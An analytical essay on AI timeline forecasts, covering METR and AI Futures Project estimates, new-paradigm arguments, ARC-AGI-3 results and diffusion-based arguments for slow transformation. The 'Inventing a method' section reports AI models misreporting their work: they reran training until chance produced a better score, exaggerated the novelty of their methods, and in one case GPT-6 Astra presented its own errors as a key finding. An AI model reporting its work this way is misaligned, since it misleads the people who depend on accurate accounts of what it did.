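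These results are good evidence that a one-week horizon on software tasks doesn't make a model equivalent to an employee with a week to work. They are weaker evidence about the future, because neither test has been running long enough to show a trend, and when no model reaches a pass mark, the results look the same whether models are improving rapidly or not at all. Forecasters who expect general automation need to estimate how fast judgement is improving, and they can't get that figure from METR's chart.

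### A forecast that models its causes

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tries to model why progress might speed up as better AI automates more research, which in turn produces better AI. The original version of the model used METR's horizons to estimate how much progress would be needed before a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. According to Kwa, the model's date for that point could move between 2028 and 2050 depending on a single assumption about how quickly successive doublings of the horizon become easier.

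In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged this weakness in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and added that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. They came to prefer a measure of how much AI speeds up programmers. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the growth of the speed-up minus 1. For example, if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, doubling the extra 0.5 makes them twice as fast.

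In November the group sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They then estimated when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI.

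| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple feedback model by the researcher Tom Davidson | 2027, if better software alone can sustain the feedback |
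| The group's full model, limited to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the update's authors now expect this point to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

This approach has an advantage over fitting a curve to horizons, because critics can examine each link between cause and effect. But the agreement among the methods is weaker support than it looks, because several of them depend on METR's estimate or on information from Anthropic, and an error in either would move many of the dates together. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

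Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the full model had given under a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Keeping only the runs that match the new figure assumes that the measurement is correct and the model's earlier assumptions were mistaken, but the measurement has a range of 1.3 to 3 and could also be wrong. When the group also required the model to match a smaller speed-up in May, the predicted dates became later.

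*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) offers some evidence from outside Anthropic's records. In this small experiment, people spent eight hours making a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment covered only one task, with an easily measured result, and faster work by individuals does not necessarily speed up the whole field by as much.

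The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes this objection to readings of Anthropic's chart of automation levels, which the group extends in one of its methods. Narayanan expects that people will hand AI any task they can specify, and that human work will shift to the parts between tasks, which are hard to specify but still limit the overall pace. He notes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code yet release products only moderately faster. He concedes that AI research may not follow the same pattern. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much hard-to-specify work remains, which a rising share of automated tasks doesn't show.

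The forecast for 2027 will be hard to score for a similar reason. It depends on whether a company would prefer human or AI researchers if it had to choose, and no company is likely to face that choice. Measured changes in the pace of research would be a clearer test, if companies published them.

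## Arguments that transformative AI needs a new paradigm

AI could keep improving for years at tasks that a program can check and still lack something essential. Several prominent researchers believe it will, and people who expect transformative AI to come late often build on their view:

1. Current methods lack some ability that transformative AI needs.
2. Only a new paradigm can supply it.
3. New paradigms arrive slowly.
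4. Therefore transformative AI is far off.

Unlike the inference from Kuhn's cycle, this argument is valid, because a long wait does follow if all three premises are true. Forecasters who borrow from Kuhn see a technology's failures as a sign that its replacement is near, while in this argument such failures are a reason to expect a long wait.

This section uses "paradigm" in the loose industry sense of a dominant approach. In AI, that approach is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word in a vast amount of text and then train further with rewards.

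### Four critics

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, said in 2025 that scaling up LLMs would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He thinks they lack a world model, which would let a system plan by predicting the results of its actions. In April he called the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human level "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). In October he granted that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, but pointed out that no company has built a fully self-driving (Level 5) car, though a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice (凤凰网, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

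Ten days after an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported Yann LeCun repeating that training on text alone could never produce human-level intelligence. He has often supported this by comparing a large model's training data, roughly 10^14 bytes of text, with what a four-year-old has seen. In about 16,000 waking hours, at about 2 million bytes a second, the child's eyes also take in roughly 10^14 bytes. The child understands the physical world far better, so LeCun concludes that text is the wrong kind of data. But bytes are a poor measure of useful information, since one moment of vision is much like the next, and children blind from birth still learn to reason. Leading models also no longer learn from text alone.

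One of LeCun's more specific claims soon proved wrong. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by the following year.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in a 2022 essay that deep learning was "hitting a wall" and needed to be combined with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would manage fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning the basics of an unfamiliar video game within hours, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

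François Chollet, who designs the ARC-AGI tests of reasoning, said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by five to ten years, because LLMs had drawn effort away from other approaches. Afifi-Sabet (2026) quoted the remark again in October 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. He expected current methods to keep improving but not to produce a system that learns as well as a person, because models generalise from their training much worse than people do.

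In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026).

These views concern the first two premises, and people who hold them don't necessarily accept the third. LeCun said in January 2025 that he expected a new paradigm within three to five years. Sutskever gave 5 to 20 years for the system he had in mind. Anyone who cites these views to support a date several decades away needs separate evidence that new paradigms arrive slowly.

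### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues argued in *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026) that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by the models' existing knowledge. In March, the ARC Prize foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a good test of that claim because its games are unfamiliar. People can solve all of these small games, which come without instructions, so a player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal.

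The Decoder reports that every leading model scored below 1 per cent at launch. The next scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), and the highest from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). All these scores are for the standard setup.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
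| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also describes a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which keeps their hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with the adapted one. When the test came out, Chollet denied that models scored badly only because of the standard setup. He was largely right, since better models have scored far higher with it. But the difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores shows that software around a model can supply some of what seems to be missing from the model itself.

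ARC Prize had also expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. In the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for AGI.

ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and developers can train models on the public games or on similar ones. The results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that current methods can't learn unfamiliar rules, but much weaker evidence about work in which nobody has defined success.

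Marcus took the same result as support for his position. Astra recorded the objects and rules of each game in a compact notation of its own, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product use symbolic world models. He may be right that AI needs symbols, and the result supports that version of the first premise. But a neural network wrote these symbols without a separate symbolic system, which undermines the second premise.

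He added in early September that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks in his bet. The video-game task now looks closer, though commercial games are much more complicated than ARC Prize's.

### Open problems in mathematics

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needed insight, and it remained unproven for another 14 years. *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (Howlett) reported that in August 2026 Claude could not prove it but made significant progress on a related problem. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude's help, and specialists in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, verified the result. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters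 still expected one in 2035.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus argued that current AI could not have produced the proof alone. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months, and he and Claude relied on the proof checker Lean and its library of more than two million lines of mathematics. Marcus compared the proof to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion, which did not lead to much else. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude writes software and does many other kinds of work. But fields such as medicine and business have nothing like Lean to check each step.

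AI also still fails at most open problems. According to Pixel Magazine, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 unsolved problems in one benchmark, and no other model solved any. Even so, anyone who believed in 2024 that current methods could never contribute to a major mathematical discovery was wrong.

### Inventing a method

The best recent evidence for the critics comes from a test of original research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked models to invent a way of training AI. Epoch AI judged their work against a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The technique came from a recent paper that two of the models had not seen. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

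Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the paper's improvement on a generous assessment, and 15 per cent after an adjustment for its slower training. Sol seems to have copied it from earlier methods it had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both exaggerated in their write-ups how new their methods were. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper still failed to match its improvement, so models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as finding them.

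The test has no human comparison group. Epoch AI chose a paper that reported a success, which many capable researchers with the same computing budget might also have failed to match. The test used only one paper. Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it tried models on its own office work. Hong reports that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in a pilot experiment, causing 22 per cent of the runs to return no answer. The model then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

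Such mistakes matter for transformative AI if the economy can't change dramatically without machines that have original ideas and notice their own errors. But the critics' claims are mostly about human-level AI or AGI, and AI could conceivably transform the economy without matching people at everything. The first premise therefore needs an argument about which abilities transformative AI requires, as well as a list of things models do badly.

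### Which changes count as a new paradigm

Defenders of current methods reply that the field keeps making large changes without needing a new paradigm. In 2024, developers began training models to reason, and the models soon gained abilities that had seemed out of reach. The developers were still building LLMs, with the same kind of neural network, the same chips and often the same staff.

Chollet saw a sharper change with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), he pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-3 had scored 0 per cent on the first ARC-AGI test in 2020, and GPT-4o only 5 per cent in 2024. The o3 model then scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with much more computing. ARC Prize (2025) called reasoning systems a new paradigm and ranked them with the invention of LLMs, but said that AGI still needed new ideas.

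If reasoning training was a new paradigm, Chollet was right that the older models would not solve his test. But the new paradigm arrived within months of his remark about a delay of five to ten years, and it came from OpenAI, so the third premise failed. If reasoning training was only an improvement to LLMs, the first two premises failed for that test. Someone who switches between these descriptions can protect the argument from any result by calling every success a new paradigm and treating every remaining weakness as proof that another is needed.

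GPT-6 Astra could also be called either a new paradigm or a routine upgrade, depending on whether an observer looks at its design or its results, and on which results they choose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, all of which are familiar. Latent Space calls it "lightly looped", which probably means that its design has changed so that it passes information through some of the same layers more than once. ARC Prize saw a step change in ability, but Astra scored exactly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on the overall index of another tester, Artificial Analysis.

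Critics can make the claim testable by naming the methods they consider current, an ability those methods will not produce, and a date. For example, they could predict that before 2030, no system whose network stays fixed after training will learn a new office job from a month of practice. Marcus's bet is also testable, although it names only abilities and a date. He will lose if AI does eight of the tasks by then, whatever method it uses.

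### The wait for two breakthroughs

Suppose a critic is right that AI needs two more breakthroughs, and that breakthroughs arrive at random at a steady average rate of λ a year. The chance that none arrives within t years is e^(−λt), and the chance of exactly one is λt times that. The chance that at least two arrive is therefore:

P = 1 − e^(−λt)(1 + λt)

If one arrives every five years on average, λ is 0.2. The median wait for two is then 8.4 years, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 24 years. The chance that both arrive is 12 per cent within three years and 26 per cent within five. At this rate, someone who accepts the first two premises still has to take early dates seriously.

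The estimated rate of new paradigms depends on what counts as one. For 2012 to 2026, a strict count might include only LLMs and reasoning training. A broader count might also include deep reinforcement learning, the transformer (the network design behind LLMs), training from human feedback, and agents that use software tools, which would bring the total to six and triple the estimated rate.

| Basis for the rate | Average gap | Median wait for two more | 90% range |
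|---|---|---|---|
| Two paradigms in 14 years | 7 years | 11.7 years | 2.5–33 years |
| Assumed rate | 5 years | 8.4 years | 1.8–24 years |
| Six paradigms in 14 years | 2.3 years | 3.9 years | 0.8–11 years |

Much of this difference comes from counting small paradigms in the past but not in the future. If six small paradigms amount to two large ones, a forecaster who thinks AI needs two more large ones should expect it to need six more small ones. The median is then 13 years, close to the 11.7 years for a forecaster who counts only large ones. People who count many past paradigms but only two future ones are assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the remaining problems are comparatively easy.

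Even if forecasters agree on how many breakthroughs have occurred, they can estimate the rate only roughly. If two breakthroughs arrived in 14 years, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the average gap runs from about 2 to 39 years. The calculation of the median wait also assumes that every breakthrough supplies one of the missing abilities. If only half do, the median wait at the assumed rate doubles to almost 17 years. An idea may also need many years of hardware improvements before it works well, as back-propagation did. Alternatively, a needed idea may already be published and lack only the hardware.

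### Davidson's priors

Tom Davidson, whose feedback model the AI Futures Project also used, found a way to avoid counting paradigms. In his *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021), he imagined somebody who has been cut off from the world since AI research began in 1956. They learn how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has yet built AGI, but nothing about what AI can do. Each year is a trial that may succeed, and each failure makes success in the next one look slightly less likely. After n failures, the chance of success within the next m trials is:

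P = m / (m + n + 1/f − 1)

Here f is the chance of success on the first trial. Davidson estimated it from how often other ambitious research efforts had succeeded, and preferred a value of about 1 in 300. By the end of 2020, 64 trials had failed, so the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/(16 + 64 + 299), or 4 per cent. The formula is Alexander's version of Lindy's law with 299 imaginary years of failure added to the record.

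Davidson also defined trials as increases of 1 per cent in research effort or in computing power. These definitions gave higher probabilities because both inputs were growing fast. Weighing all the definitions, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8 per cent, with a range of 1 to 18 per cent.

This method avoids one difficult choice but requires others, including the value of f. The simple version gives 9 per cent if f is 1 in 100 and 1.5 per cent if it is 1 in 1,000, a sixfold difference and twice the difference that comes from counting paradigms. The method also leaves out the evidence that most people would now consider decisive. At the end of 2026, the simple version gives only a 2.6 per cent chance of AGI in the next ten years. This is lower than its ten-year figure in 2020, because it counts six more failures and does not include anything AI learned to do in that time. Davidson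 meant his figures as a starting point to be adjusted with other evidence. They are still useful against the claim that the long failure to build AGI makes it nearly impossible in the next decade or two.

### AI that helps to find the next paradigm

A rate of breakthroughs based on the past may be too low if AI now helps with the research. The AI Futures Project estimated that AI by itself was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. If breakthroughs also came 1.7 times as often, the median wait for two would fall from 8.4 to 4.9 years, and the chance of getting both within three years would rise from 12 to 27 per cent.

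But AI may speed up routine work much more than discovery. Suppose researchers spend half the time before a breakthrough looking for the idea and the other half building and testing it. If AI helps only with the second half, even instant building and testing would at most double the rate of breakthroughs, and the median wait could not fall below 4.2 years. The poor results in Epoch AI's invention test make this a serious possibility.

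However, a model can help people find the missing ability without having it. Researchers who can run more experiments will abandon bad ideas sooner, and may notice results they would otherwise have had no time to look for. Epoch AI plans to repeat its invention test on a larger scale, which should give some indication of whether AI is also getting better at finding the ideas.

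## Arguments from how slowly earlier technologies spread

Some people expect transformative AI to come late even though they think AI's abilities will keep improving quickly. They argue that an economy takes decades to absorb a major technology, however well it works. The best-known version of the argument is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and divide its path into the economy into four stages:

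1. Invention: researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
2. Innovation: companies build products with those methods.
3. Adoption: a person or firm decides to use a product.
4. Diffusion: use spreads through society, while firms, laws and habits change to suit it.

Each stage has its own speed limit. A company can release a new model to millions of people in a day, but those people still have to learn what it does well and change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the speed of progress in methods "not directly relevant" to AI's effects, because benefits and risks come mostly from use. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

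Narayanan and Kapoor have since made their argument more conditional. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that the framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. He also thinks today's models could do a wide range of valuable work without further improvement, though firms and regulators might need a couple of decades to make that possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and organisations to set the pace of change.

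The forecast is hard to score. Narayanan and Kapoor call it their median outcome but give no probabilities, and "decades" could mean twenty years or sixty, so it is unclear which economic figures in 2035 would be evidence against it.

### Electric motors in factories

The main historical example in these arguments comes from the economist Paul David's 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer". Economists were then puzzled that computers seemed to have done little for productivity, and David pointed out that the same had once been true of electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* cites figures from David's article showing that by 1900 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. The factory figure reached about half in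 the early 1920s.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the shafts turned even when only a few machines were in use. Many owners at first just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some energy but changed little else. The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates this whole change to between 1880 and 1930 and concludes that greater output from the same capital and labour mattered more than the energy savings.

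Owners had good reason to wait, because replacing a steam-powered factory that still worked was often unprofitable. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) finds that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated markedly only after the First World War, as the new kind of factory spread.

Firms adopting AI face only part of this delay. They can run it on computers they already own, so they don't have to wait for a building to wear out. But they do have to reorganise work, and a firm that adds AI to an unchanged process is like a factory owner who switched to electricity but kept the shafts. Forecasters need to know how long reorganisation takes without new buildings, but they can't learn this from the history of electrification, because factories reorganised work and replaced their buildings at the same time.

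Forecasters can also choose the starting date. Productivity gains from electricity appeared about 40 years after Edison's power station opened. The same lag for AI would end in 2062 if counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022, in 2052 if counted from AlexNet, and in the late 1990s if counted from the perceptron.

David's comparison held up reasonably well for computers, since American productivity growth sped up in the second half of the 1990s. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* later defended it against sceptics who thought electrification and computerisation had little in common. But David did not present the delay as a law. The summary of *Computer and Dynamo*, his longer version of the argument, stresses the "contingent, path-dependent nature" of such transitions, meaning that their course depends on particular events and earlier choices. Some technologies have also spread much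 faster. Electricity's rise from 5 to 50 per cent in about 20 years implies roughly 30 years from 10 to 90 per cent on a logistic curve, and electronic cash registers covered that range in four. A cash register changed one job in a shop while electricity changed whole factories, so electricity is a better comparison for AI that requires new ways of working than for AI that fits into existing ones.

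### The comparison with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have been delayed, and people often conclude that general AI will be late too. Prospect lists this comparison among Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting a slow transformation. But only some causes of the delays apply to other kinds of AI.

| Cause of delay for self-driving cars | Does it apply to other AI? |
|---|---|
| Errors can kill | In medicine, aviation and similar work, but not in most office work |
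| Somebody is liable for harm | Wherever a firm must answer for the result |
| Rare situations cause failures | Widely, though many failures are cheaper |
| Companies must build and maintain a fleet | Mostly not, though data centres can limit use |
| Approval comes one place at a time | Only in regulated work |
| Passengers can't use a car that is only partly safe | No, if people can check the AI's work before using it |

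In a close parallel, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection.

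Reliability also matters in less dangerous work. An AI agent that completes 70 per cent of tasks might succeed every time on the same 70 per cent, and a firm can then give it those tasks and keep the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably on three in ten attempts at any task, which makes it much harder to use unsupervised. The two agents would usually get the same benchmark score. Narayanan and his colleagues measured consistency and other aspects of reliability in models released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

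People can still get a lot of use from unreliable AI if they can check its work cheaply. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, the AI succeeds with probability p, and checking the result takes c hours. If the person redoes every failure, the expected time with AI is c + (1 − p)T. That is less than T whenever:

c < pT

An AI that succeeds half the time at a two-hour task saves time as long as checking its work takes less than an hour. This calculation assumes that the checker catches every mistake and that a failure only means redoing the work. Neither assumption holds for a car in traffic, where a passenger can't review a turn before the car makes it. The biggest weakness of the comparison is that AI can spread through office work at a success rate too low for a robotaxi.

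Forecasters sometimes also use the comparison with self-driving cars to correct forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Self-driving cars arrived later than carmakers promised, but most recent forecasts of AI's abilities have been too cautious. A forecaster who adds several years to every AI date because cars were late is correcting AI forecasts for a mistake that carmakers made.

### Trying AI, working with it and producing more

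Claims about how fast AI is spreading often conflict because they are based on different measures. Narayanan and Kapoor cite three US figures from a study of generative AI, systems such as chatbots that produce text or images.

| Measure | August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Adults who used generative AI | 40% |
| Share of work hours that involved it | 0.5–3.5% |
| Estimated gain in labour productivity | 0.125–0.875 percentage points |

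The study found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20 per cent of adults within three years of its mass-market launch. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a PC was expensive, while anyone can open a chatbot for free, and that most people used generative AI infrequently. They think it may have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by hours of use.

The productivity figure is less direct evidence than the other two because it is estimated from usage rather than from observed output. At both ends of the range it is exactly a quarter of the share of work hours, so it appears to be based on the assumption that people get 25 per cent more done in the hours when they use AI.

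All three figures also predate the release of OpenAI's first reasoning model. In addition, a single measurement of adoption doesn't show how fast it is growing. A technology that accounts for 2 per cent of work hours could be near the start of a 40-year transition or a 10-year one.

The 2025 guide argues that counting users can exaggerate how fast a technology is spreading. ChatGPT had about 100 million users two months after its launch, but apparently only about 200 million a year later. Almost a year after reasoning models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on a given day. Use of these models rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The earlier figure was low partly because of people's habits and partly because the menu was awkward, a problem the company fixed with one release. A survey by the American Medical Association suggests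 that some uses of AI spread more slowly. Most doctors used AI for something, but the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

Software companies have adopted AI especially quickly. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did that part instantly and nothing else changed, an engineer would produce at most 50 per cent more. The rest of the job includes working out what customers need, testing the product and being accountable for it. He thinks these parts may even be growing.

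National statistics showed little effect from AI by the spring of 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about the labour market. By their account, he cited average GDP growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These figures rule out a large effect, but a productivity gain of less than one percentage point would be hard to see in them and could still be growing. Even the effect on a single occupation can be unclear. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor listed translators among the few workers who had suffered substantial job losses, but in 2026 Narayanan described their employment as more or less stable.

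### When AI can do the work and when the economy changes

This evidence does little to predict when a technology will reach a given capability. Factory owners' slowness to adopt electric motors in the 1890s did not indicate how good the motors would become, just as a hospital's slowness to buy software does not indicate what next year's models will do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and the 2025 guide explains that they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should therefore change anyone's view of their argument.

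The opposite mistake is to assume that a technology will change the economy as soon as it can do a task. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists has since grown, which counts against his advice but doesn't show how well AI reads scans.

By definition, AI is transformative only if it is able to transform the economy and is used widely enough to do so. Someone who expects AI to have that ability in 2028 but to take 30 years to spread should expect the transformation around 2058. Someone who doesn't expect the ability until 2045 but thinks AI will spread in five years should expect the transformation around 2050. Two people can therefore disagree by almost two decades about when AI will be able to transform the economy and still agree about when the transformation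 will happen.

This calculation assumes that the delay stays the same however capable AI becomes, which is the main point in dispute. An AI that could learn a job from a firm's existing documents and staff would require less reorganisation, just as lithography machines that needed few new complements took over sooner. Narayanan answers that many delays lie outside the technology. Clinical trials, for instance, can involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years, and a better model does not make disease progress faster. But most software, design and office work has no equivalent of a clinical trial. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies in other ways.

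### Effects that need few users

Some of AI's effects don't depend on wide adoption. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can cause harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. A criminal group that uses AI to break into computer networks doesn't need to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. Thompson accepts their argument about jobs but is much more worried than they are about such attacks and about biological weapons. They reply that the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and that society can strengthen its defences. This is a separate argument, and the history of factory motors isn't evidence for it.

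AI companies can also use their own models to speed up research long before most other firms have reorganised around AI. *Lab vs. Life* calls this a central difference between Narayanan and Kapoor's view and the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. A few thousand researchers would barely affect an adoption curve for the whole economy, yet their use of AI could lead to much more capable systems sooner. Forecasters who worry about theft, misuse or loss of control of such systems therefore need to track what the leading companies can do internally, as well as how many people use their products.

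### Learning from use

Slow adoption could still delay capability if AI needs experience of real work to improve. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argued that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now "needs to learn by doing". AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but their practice puts people at risk, so companies could expand it only gradually. The process took more than two decades. Much of the knowledge inside firms is unwritten, and firms may not want to share sensitive data with an AI company. Developers might therefore have to repeat this learning by doing in each industry, or even each firm.

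This reply is strongest for work whose results take months to appear or are hard to judge. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that leading AI agents had produced on open-ended problems. The reply is weaker for checkable work such as programming and mathematics, where models have improved rapidly without waiting for most of the economy to adopt them. AI research contains both kinds of work. If the checkable part is enough to sustain progress, companies can keep building more capable models while other firms are still reorganising, but otherwise the pace of adoption will also limit how fast models improve.

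Experience may also accumulate faster than it did for self-driving cars. Waymo had about 1,500 vehicles in the spring of 2025. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 200 million early users had met a new kind of failure each week, OpenAI would have had 200,000 failures a week to learn from, without having to build vehicles. But it would still have needed to know which answers had failed, and users often don't notice failures or don't report them.
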